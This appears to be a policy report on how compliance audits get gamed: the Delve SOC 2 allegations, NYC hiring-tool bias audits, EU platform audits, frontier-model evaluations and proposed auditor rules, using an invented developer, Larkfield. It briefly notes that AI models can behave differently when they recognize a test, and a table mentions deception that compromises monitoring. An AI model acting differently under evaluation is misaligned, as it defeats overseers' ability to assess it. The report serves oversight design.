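DeepDelver's company wanted a SOC 2 report in order to close sales. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies never opened the report and that they just "tick some internal box". Other customers asked for evidence behind the report, either the latest risk assessment or the results of the test of the company's defenses. The company couldn't provide it and lost several deals. These customers had discovered the problem, but none of them seems to have alerted anyone else.

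Confidentiality made copying harder to detect, because a customer who receives one SOC 2 report can't tell that hundreds of other companies have the same one. The AI audit reports in Illinois will be easier to compare because developers must publish them, though the redactions may hide the most useful parts.

The allegations against Delve became public because a spreadsheet leaked and clients were willing to study it, not because anyone had repeated the auditors' tests.

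It is impossible to estimate how common businesses that sell a pass are. The known cases probably overrepresent careless, high-volume sellers, because a seller that gives hundreds of clients the same misspelled report is much easier to catch than a consultant who writes different false records for each client. Honest advisers are also hard to count, because a company that fixes its security and passes its audit rarely makes the news.

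## What have the first AI audits, and the services sold around them, shown?

Some audits of AI systems are already compulsory, unlike SOC 2 reports. New York City has required them for automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first in late 2024. In both places the audited organization chooses and pays its auditor, as it will in Illinois, and must publish results. Neither law deals with catastrophic risk, the subject of the Illinois audit.

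### The New York calculation

A New York audit consists mostly of one calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the auditor divides each by the highest rate to get an "impact ratio" of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

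The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so no tool can fail the audit. US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but an employer with a ratio of 0.3 still complies with the New York law if it publishes the ratio. A low ratio may attract lawsuits and bad publicity, however, and an employer that wants a higher one has several legal ways to get it.

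An employer's audit can rely on pooled data from many employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men at one company but only 35 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. At the other companies in the pool, it advances 450 of 900 men and 432 of 900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.93, and the first company may publish that figure. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

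A ratio based on the median can also hide a difference among the top scorers. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 0.92. But if an employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, they might be 14 men and 6 women, a ratio of 0.43.

Missing data cause the most uncertainty. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. If the original example had 25 more applicants of unknown sex, and all were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40/125, or 0.32, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. Under this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

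### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit posted from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. About 53 percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, which means many employers published unflattering numbers. This suggests that clients don't routinely buy the result they want.

Some of the audits were still nearly worthless. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor gave imaginary applicants computer-generated random scores. Random scores come out about equal for every group, whatever the real tool does. The method appeared in the published documents, so this looks more like an empty exercise than a concealed fraud.

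One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. The auditor may have been lenient, but an employer that received a bad result could also have stopped using the tool and published nothing.

Several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits with many identical figures. DCI Consulting Group carried out all of these audits, nearly all of them on tools from the vendor HireVue. Identical results were a warning sign in the reports linked to Delve, but here they could have an innocent explanation, which is that data from several employers was pooled. The audits did not make clear whether this was the case.

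### Avoiding the audit altogether

Most employers posted no audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that over 98 percent of those companies used software to track job applicants, which often includes automated screening. Earlier counts of audits were lower. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months, and a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues found 13 separate audit reports.

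Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law covers them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that city rules apply the law only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. If a company gives the tool's score 60 percent of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40 percent, the law applies. If the company changes the weights to 50 and 50, it can argue that it needs no audit, even though the same people might still get the jobs.

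The original proposal would have covered most hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, and some employers now say theirs fall outside the final definition. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided its tool isn't covered.

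This is avoiding an audit rather than gaming one, and an employer that can avoid an audit for free has little reason to pay someone to help it pass. Frontier developers will find it harder to claim that the Illinois law does not apply to them. They can adjust how they train a model to stay under the compute threshold, but they cannot avoid the law by giving a human reviewer half the say in a decision.

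### What happened when the state checked the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75 percent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

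The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. This review is the closest thing to a backcheck under the New York law so far, although the staff reviewed documents and did not retest the tools. The department has declined to investigate all 17 fully, so nobody knows how many were real violations or how many of those were deliberate.

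All 32 companies were on the list because researchers had found their audits online, so employers that posted nothing escaped this review, much as KPMG had expected to escape attention by not registering its tax shelters. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year. If a proper audit costs $20,000, a company that cares only about money will buy one if it thinks the chance of paying the full penalty is above 3.7 percent. The Comptroller's findings gave most employers little reason to think the chance was that high.

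The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but did not agree to create a process for finding violators without a complaint. Its approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has been more aggressive since the start of the year, with a larger budget and more staff. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

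### Who audited Europe's platforms, and what they found

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 European audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The other two auditors were FTI Consulting, for X, and Holistic AI, for Wikipedia. Many of the accounting firms already had business with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*.

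An auditor gives a separate opinion on each of a platform's duties and usually an overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
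| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The overall opinions make the auditors look much tougher than the opinions on single duties do. One failed duty generally seems to be enough for a negative overall opinion. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 6 percent chance of failing each one has a 95 percent chance of failing at least one. Still, firms that sold automatic passes would not have given 19 of 23 clients a negative overall opinion.

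KPMG describes the fall in negative opinions as steady improvement. That is plausible, since platforms had a year to fix what the first auditors had found. But KPMG audits platforms itself, the 2025 figures include four services audited for the first time, and nobody independently rechecked a sample of the results. Negative opinions could also have fallen because auditors became more lenient or a platform changed auditors.

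Wikipedia moved in the opposite direction. It was the only service with no negative opinions in 2024 and had the highest share of them in 2025, even though it kept the same auditor. KPMG's method may exaggerate the change, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each verdict to every duty in the article. Even so, Wikipedia's case is a counterexample to the idea that an auditor is always lenient with a client it wants to keep.

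### How auditors handled vague duties

Auditors were most willing to fault services on duties that are easy to check. In 2025, 43 percent of reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and to explain how to challenge those decisions. The duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or civic debate, are much vaguer. In the first round of audits, X was the only service to receive a negative opinion on them.

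Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined how EY audited Facebook. Auditors have to state the criteria they use to judge compliance with each duty. EY copied the wording of the law and added any definitions of vague terms that Meta, Facebook's owner, already had. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY wrote in its assurance report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

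The law required Facebook to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The audits did at least make these definitions public, so that regulators and critics could object to them.

Auditors took a similar approach to the risk assessments, mostly checking that a platform had a documented process for rating its risks, not whether the ratings were right. Platforms must also assess risks before launching a feature that could have a "critical impact". Albert found at least three audits in which the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, without saying whether the platform should already have assessed a particular feature. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no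 opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

The audits were also loose on an easier duty, which requires platforms to let influencers label paid posts. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on this duty. The auditors interpreted it differently and tested it with varying rigor, but found all eight platforms compliant.

This caution was defensible, because the law was new, nobody had agreed on benchmarks, and a court or the Commission might have rejected a strict standard that an auditor devised. Holznagel replies that the law tells auditors to assess compliance, which they can't do without deciding what it requires. None of this proves that the platforms gamed their audits, but the auditors' caution gave them the same advantage that Larkfield, the invented developer, would gain by softening its framework. In both cases, the company writes much of the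 standard that the auditor applies.

### X changes its auditor

The auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so the audits are least informative about the duties that worry the regulator most. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. They argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised its members to take this position. Albert thinks the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in the law.

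FTI Consulting did not follow this advice when it audited X in 2024. It gave negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risk, even though the Commission had an open investigation. Among other things, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never gave the auditor that assessment.

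X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission might reach a different view. For the 2025 audit, X replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. BDO gave no negative opinion on any single duty, but its overall opinion was negative because so many investigations were open.

X's switch to BDO is the clearest public sign of auditor shopping in an AI-related audit. X could have predicted what BDO would do, because BDO belonged to the group that had published the advice. But nobody outside X knows why it switched, and some other EU laws require companies to change auditors from time to time. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress had a new auditor in the second.

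### The 2026 round

Platforms began publishing their third round of reports in late November 2026, and some are still missing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) identifies child safety as the dominant subject. Most platforms now compare their practices with the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission issued in July 2025.

Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had kept FTI after the first such finding. FTI could compare Pornhub with official guidelines instead of relying only on the company's definitions, which made a negative finding easier to defend.

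The platforms' reports now discuss generative AI throughout, whereas a year earlier most companies called it an emerging threat. The audit duty will also soon extend to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the chatbot's search function will need independent audits. OpenAI will therefore have to hire an auditor under European law, probably before it hires one under the Illinois Act.

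### Voluntary evaluations of frontier models

No law required the outside evaluations that frontier developers have allowed so far. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, at the start of 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and on products anyone could use. Evaluators who saw more usually worked under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms were rarely public. They also report that developers could substantially influence the timing of the work, its scope and what was published about it.

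Suppose Larkfield gives an evaluator ten days with a nearly finished model, asks only about biological weapons, and keeps the right to approve the report. The evaluator truthfully reports finding nothing alarming. Readers would not learn that the evaluator had wanted thirty days and asked to test the model's hacking skills too. Larkfield has broken no rule, since it did not have to invite anyone. But readers of such a report can't tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad news.

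Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where the auditor depends heavily on information from the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. These contributors should know the practice well, but their employers could also gain from a larger market for audits.

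The Illinois Act will take some of these choices away from developers, but they will still choose the auditor and have much control over the timing. AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, which is a problem even for an auditor with full access.

### What is on sale now

The services around these audits are mostly unremarkable. Law firms offer to work out which rules apply and to look for problems before a regulator does. DLA Piper advises employers to have outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits. This works as a trial audit whose results the company can usually keep confidential, because they are part of its lawyers' advice. Using the review to fix a hiring tool is honest preparation, but a company could also use it to find out which data would give a better ratio, or to argue that the law doesn't cover the tool. Confidentiality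 encourages companies to look for problems, but it would also make it hard for anyone else to discover that a company had ignored the problems it found.

Other firms sell software. The audit firm Eticas built ITACA_144 to "streamline employer compliance" with the New York law, as its chief executive and lead data scientist explain in Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. ITACA_144 is a standard product that narrows the firm's broader method for detecting bias to the minimum the law requires. But its makers also criticize the law's limits in public, which a business that depended on those limits would have little reason to do. More general AI-governance software lists a company's AI systems, matches them with legal duties and stores evidence for auditors. As with software for SOC 2 audits, the risk is that a client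 will accept ready-made evidence of things it has not done.

Audit firms also tell clients what auditors are finding. KPMG's comparison of the European reports identifies the duties on which platforms most often fail. A platform can use it to fix those problems, or to spend money only where an auditor is likely to look. The Dutch firm that published the comparison belongs to the same international network as the US firm that sold BLIPS, but nothing in the comparison resembles a tax shelter. Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's review, published on DCI Consulting Group's website, ends by inviting readers to contact DCI about audits. Bad news about enforcement helps firms sell their services, but the customers it brings in may have neglected a real duty.

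Companies can also buy certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. An outside body checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses its risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so it does not show that any particular model is safe. It would not replace the New York calculation or the Illinois audit, though a developer could give the same records to its Illinois auditor. Certification works much as it does for ISO 27001, a security standard, and Delve allegedly sent its clients to a certification mill for their ISO 27001 certificates.

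| Service | Honest preparation | How it could become gaming | Public evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on which rules apply | Finds tools the company had overlooked | Redesigns a process on paper to escape the audit | Some employers claim to be exempt, for unknown reasons |
| Confidential trial audit | Finds problems in time to fix them | Finds the most flattering data and hides the rest | None found |
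| Compliance or governance software | Organizes real records | Supplies evidence of work nobody did | None found for AI audits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Checks how the company manages AI | Sells certificates with little examination | None found for this standard |
| The audit itself | Tests the system or company | Uses meaningless data or lenient criteria | Random test scores in New York; X's change of auditor, with an unknown motive |

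None of the offers from DLA Piper, WilmerHale, Eticas, DCI or KPMG promises a pass or ties the fee to one. There is no public evidence that anyone has forged records for a New York or European audit. This is limited reassurance, because confidential advice leaves little public evidence and neither law provides for routine rechecks of audits. Most New York employers also had an easier option than fraud, since they could post no audit results and expect nobody to ask for them.

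## Which countermeasures could AI regulators adopt?

The Illinois legislature required audits but created no license or register for auditors. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

### New rules for auditors

The first law, AB 1405, requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors on its website by January 1, 2029, along with a way to report misconduct by auditors. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It is unclear whether this includes the Illinois audit, because California requires a similar safety framework but AB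 1405 does not affect audits that other statutes already require.

An auditor registers by paying a yearly fee, listing its certifications, and describing its procedures and the standards it uses. It doesn't have to pass an examination. Once registered, it must follow several rules:

- **Conflicts of interest.** It may not audit a company if their relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, or if it would have to evaluate its own work. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as a conflict.
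- **Job offers.** Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the auditee for the subject of the audit.
- **Whistleblowers.** It may not stop its own employees from reporting violations to the state, or retaliate against those who do.
- **Removal.** The agency may investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor must first have a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

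Under the ban on self-review, a firm that had tested Larkfield's models for biological risks could not audit its own tests. Another useful rule requires the auditor to report any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. If Larkfield withheld records from the auditor, readers of the report could learn about it.

The rule on job offers is weaker than the original 2025 version, which also made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the wait as a way to prevent collusion. Under the final law, an auditor could sign a favorable report and apply for a job with the client days later. Legislators also dropped an explicit ban on knowingly making material misrepresentations in a report, though other laws may still punish fraud.

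The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors as "independent verification organizations", meaning they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI. By January 1, 2028, the state must develop criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee must not depend on the result.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) puts the Government Operations Agency in charge of this program, but the summary on the same page names a new state commission. The summary and the text differ because legislators first chose the attorney general, then a commission, and finally the agency, according to the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

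Lawmakers also removed a provision that could have created a powerful reason to game the assessments. Under the 2025 version, if someone sued a developer over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Certification would have protected the developer much as an opinion letter protected the buyer of a tax shelter. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit but not conclusive.

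Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) includes HB 797, which required a legislative commission to consider a framework for independent verification organizations and, if it recommended one, to consider whether the state could license them. The commission had until November 1, 2026, to report. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* suggests that legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

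### Is a registry without standards premature?

Supporters of the California laws said the state needed to know who was auditing AI systems before it came to depend on them. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a register would help companies that had never bought an audit find a qualified firm. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported the two bills as complementary, saying one would identify the auditors and the other would improve the standards they applied.

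The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called AB 1405 premature, arguing that the state was acting before comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight existed, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). They expected inconsistent audits that could damage trust in auditing. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, made a similar objection to SB 813, warning that a state designation could make an auditor look credible to customers and courts even though the bill required no minimum experience.

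This objection became stronger as SB 813 moved through the legislature. The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission to write standards. The Chamber objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In August legislators removed the commission and the state's duty to write standards, and kept only working groups to help identify existing ones. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognized standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

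The industry groups therefore opposed both a registry without standards and the state body that would have written the standards. Their position is consistent if international organizations should write them instead, as the Business Software Alliance argues. But the Chamber itself says such organizations take many years to agree, and the Illinois audits start in 2028.

Under AB 1405, an audit mill could register in California and would have to print its registration number on its advertisements. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but some customers will probably treat it as one. But with a register, the state knows whom to investigate and whistleblowers have somewhere to report. Registration would help more if the agency also had to inspect auditors. AB 1405 only lets it investigate complaints, an approach that has worked poorly in New York City.

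The agency estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which could keep out small specialist firms. The state may charge less, but taxpayers would then make up the difference.

### How thorough should an audit be?

A useful standard would specify how thoroughly an auditor must investigate, which the Illinois Act does not do. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

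| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months; internal records, interviews and some access to the models' inner workings | Careless practices; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
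| 3: High | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; secret major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

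They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the first level, the auditor accepts most of what the company says, so a seller of invented safety records could easily deceive the auditor. At the second, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence and repeats some of the company's own tests. Forged minutes of a safety meeting are less useful if the auditor also interviews the people who supposedly attended.

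Even an accurate audit can mislead if it covers the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor finds a company's best-known product well controlled but never examines a riskier model elsewhere in the company. A company can also loosen a filter or give a model a new tool after the auditor has left. Larkfield could exploit both weaknesses by choosing which model the auditor sees and when. A law that set a minimum level would work better if it also let the auditor choose which systems to examine.

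A $1 million audit would cost a company at the Illinois revenue threshold 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The levels draw on auditing and safety practice in other industries, but nobody has shown that they would reduce gaming of AI audits.

### Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund

A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer and pay the auditors from a fund that all developers pay into. A developer could object to a conflict of interest but could not choose a replacement. Illinois would have to amend its law to allow this.

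Assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a central fund is the countermeasure with the best evidence. Both were part of a package that sharply reduced false reports in Gujarat, but a regulator that copied only those parts might get a much smaller improvement.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Five audits a year at $1 million each would cost $5 million, about what the developers would pay if they hired the auditors themselves. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the auditee to pay for audits at the third level and above.

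A shortage of auditors is a harder problem. Suppose only four firms can audit Larkfield and two of them already sell it consulting. The regulator can choose only between the other two, so Larkfield can easily guess which one it will get. Having the regulator assign the auditor still helps, because Larkfield can't reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. But the auditor now has to satisfy whoever controls the fund that pays it, which could be a problem if that official wants good news. The regulator could reduce that risk by publishing how it assigns auditors and keeping each one for a fixed term of perhaps three years.

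### Backchecks by a public body

Suppose Larkfield's auditor reports that the company carried out all 20 of the risk assessments it promised, but three never took place. A public inspector who picks four of the 20 at random has a 51 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing three. With eight, the chance is 81 percent. The inspector would only need to look for signs that the assessments happened, such as computer logs from the time and the memories of the staff involved, rather than repeat them.

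Repeating a test of a model's abilities is harder because the developer would have to keep a copy of the model and its settings exactly as the auditor found them, and repeating an assessment that rests on judgment is even harder.

The Gujarat experiment supports backchecks too, and the New York State Comptroller's review showed that even rereading documents can turn up potential violations that an enforcer missed. If repeating a fifth of an audit's work costs a fifth as much as the audit, backchecks on five $1 million audits would cost about $1 million a year, not counting the cost of building an expert staff.

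Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body modeled on the regulator of US financial auditors. It would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In Illinois, such a body would need more access than officials have now, because an inspector might find little in a redacted report to compare with the original evidence.

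### Should the government do the audits itself?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, argue that how much auditing public bodies should do depends on what the auditor is examining. They studied nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when failures could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, and checking a company's claims was expensive. They also did more in markets with few companies.

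Aviation officials help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence under official oversight. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar split for AI, with public bodies taking part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could handle company governance, security and tests that use only a model's answers. Public bodies could also appoint those firms from a pool according to their expertise.

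Stein and colleagues show who does the auditing in these industries, but they did not directly measure how effective any of the nine regimes was. The pattern could therefore partly reflect history or lobbying.

The main advantage of public auditors is that they don't need to win the developer's business again next year. Their main disadvantage is limited capacity. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited California's limited resources and expertise as a reason to rely on private auditors. A public body can also lose capacity quickly, as the IRS did when its workforce shrank by a quarter in 2025.

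Illinois could start with a smaller version, in which state or federal experts run the few most dangerous tests and private auditors do the rest. The private auditors would then not have to handle the most sensitive information about biological weapons, and the public experts could leave tasks such as checking how well Larkfield keeps its minutes to them.

### Making advisers disclose standard products

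AI regulators could also borrow a rule from tax law that requires advisers to report certain products to the regulator and hand over client lists on request. For AI audits, the rule could apply when an adviser's fee depends on a clean report, or when the adviser sells the same method of avoiding an audit to several clients.

Requiring advisers to report the standard products they sell would suit New York City's hiring law better than the Illinois Act. If a consultant showed 200 employers how to cut a hiring tool's weight from 60 percent to 50 percent so that they could claim to need no audit, the consultant would file one form, and the city could then contact all 200. Without the form, the city would have to find them one at a time. The Illinois Act covers frontier developers, which are so few that most of their advisers would probably sell tailored advice and have no standard product to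 report.

A duty to report would need a careful definition of what must be reported. If it covered every standard document sold to more than one client, honest software companies would have to report nearly everything they sell, and officials could face defensive filings like those European tax authorities received. Lawyers would also object that client lists and advice are confidential, and an adviser who forges records is unlikely to report that service.

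US tax advisers delivered client lists on time when the IRS asked, but there is little sign that the IRS used disclosures to discover new schemes. KPMG's experience suggests that regulators should charge penalties for each client instead of each form. Otherwise, the penalty for hiding a product is the same however many clients buy it.

A cheaper option is to require every audit report to name the outside firms that prepared evidence for the auditor and disclose whether their pay depended on the result. The Illinois report must list the people who carried out the audit but need not list those who helped the company prepare. If the same software vendor and auditor appeared together in dozens of favorable reports, an inspector could examine those reports first.

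### Raising the penalties

The table compares Illinois's maximum fines with companies' annual revenue, starting at the law's $500 million threshold, and shows how long each company takes to earn enough to pay them.

| Annual revenue | First violation ($1 million) | Later violation ($3 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2%, or 18 hours | 0.6%, or 53 hours |
| $2 billion (Larkfield) | 0.05%, or 4 hours | 0.15%, or 13 hours |
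| $20 billion | 0.005%, or 26 minutes | 0.015%, or 79 minutes |

If Larkfield saves $5 million by skipping promised tests and expects a 20 percent chance of being caught, the maximum fine for a first violation has an expected cost of $200,000. A fine would have to reach $25 million, or 1.25 percent of Larkfield's revenue, to cancel out the savings.

The total could be higher if a court counted each missed test as a separate violation. Three missed tests could then cost $1 million plus two fines of $3 million each, or $7 million. Larkfield would still expect to gain unless it thought the chance of being caught was above 71 percent. These figures leave out the damage to its reputation.

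A cap based on revenue would solve the problem of scale. With a 2 percent cap, Larkfield would face a penalty of up to $40 million, and a company at the threshold would face up to $10 million. In Australia, the maximum penalty for promoters of tax schemes can reach 10 percent of their annual turnover.

For advisers and auditors, basing the penalty on their fees makes more sense. If an adviser earns $1 million for helping Larkfield mislead its auditor, a fine of half that amount leaves the adviser a profit even if the state catches every case. A fine of three times the fee makes the work unprofitable only if the chance of being caught is above one in three. AB 1405 sets no fines, though an auditor removed from the register could lose all its covered work in California.

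Higher caps on fines cost the state little to enact, but they make companies fight penalties harder. Fines can also be unfair when they ignore the size of the offense, as Congress found with its flat penalty for undisclosed tax shelters. A legislature could limit this problem by reserving the largest fines for concealment and false statements. It would still need backchecks or something similar, because a large fine is a weak deterrent if companies don't expect to be caught.

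### Judging arrangements by their substance

A rule modeled on the substance rules in tax law could let a court ignore an arrangement whose main purpose was to avoid an audit duty.

Such a rule would work well only in some cases. If Larkfield moved a model to a separate company for one week each year, while the auditor was visiting, a court could easily tell that the move was meant to avoid the audit. But if Larkfield stays below the compute threshold by training a small successor on its large model's output, it can truthfully say that small models are cheaper to run. A court would then have trouble establishing that Larkfield cared more about avoiding the audit than about cutting costs.

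Here a better definition might work better than a general rule about purpose. If the large model used 3 × 10^25 operations to write the training text, and the law added them to the successor's own 9 × 10^25, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 and the audit would cover the successor. Developers could then try to get around the new definition, for example by buying the text from another company, so a general rule would still be a useful backup.

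Auditors could also apply the idea to a developer's promises. If Larkfield changes "will test" to "will consider testing", its auditor could compare the new framework with the old one and report that the company now promises less. This would take very little work and give readers information that a finding of "substantial compliance" hides.

The tax evidence offers only modest support for a broad rule. The approval requirements that came with the American and British rules protect ordinary planning but slow enforcement. AI developers would face even more uncertainty than taxpayers do, since courts have decided almost no cases about what an AI audit is meant to achieve. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by telling developers in advance whether it would accept a particular arrangement.

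### Scarce experts, trade secrets and competing credentials

All of these measures need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit, but that other experts could take part if they disclose theirs. Many frontier developers have been private companies, and their former employees can't always sell their shares quickly. A strict ban on owning shares could therefore leave too few auditors. The risk of a shortage may also be an argument against the 12-month wait that California dropped.

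An auditor with few clients also has trouble staying independent of each one. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. To keep every client below 15 percent, an auditor needs at least seven. There may not be seven large frontier developers to audit, so specialist firms would need other work or a looser limit.

Developers have good reasons to protect their secrets, especially if the same auditor also works for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors access safely, such as having them work on the developer's premises, use monitored computers, or divide the work so that nobody sees everything. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without seeing its contents. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial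 use. An auditor's notes could stay in a locked archive at the developer's office, where a public inspector could read them later. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors already do.

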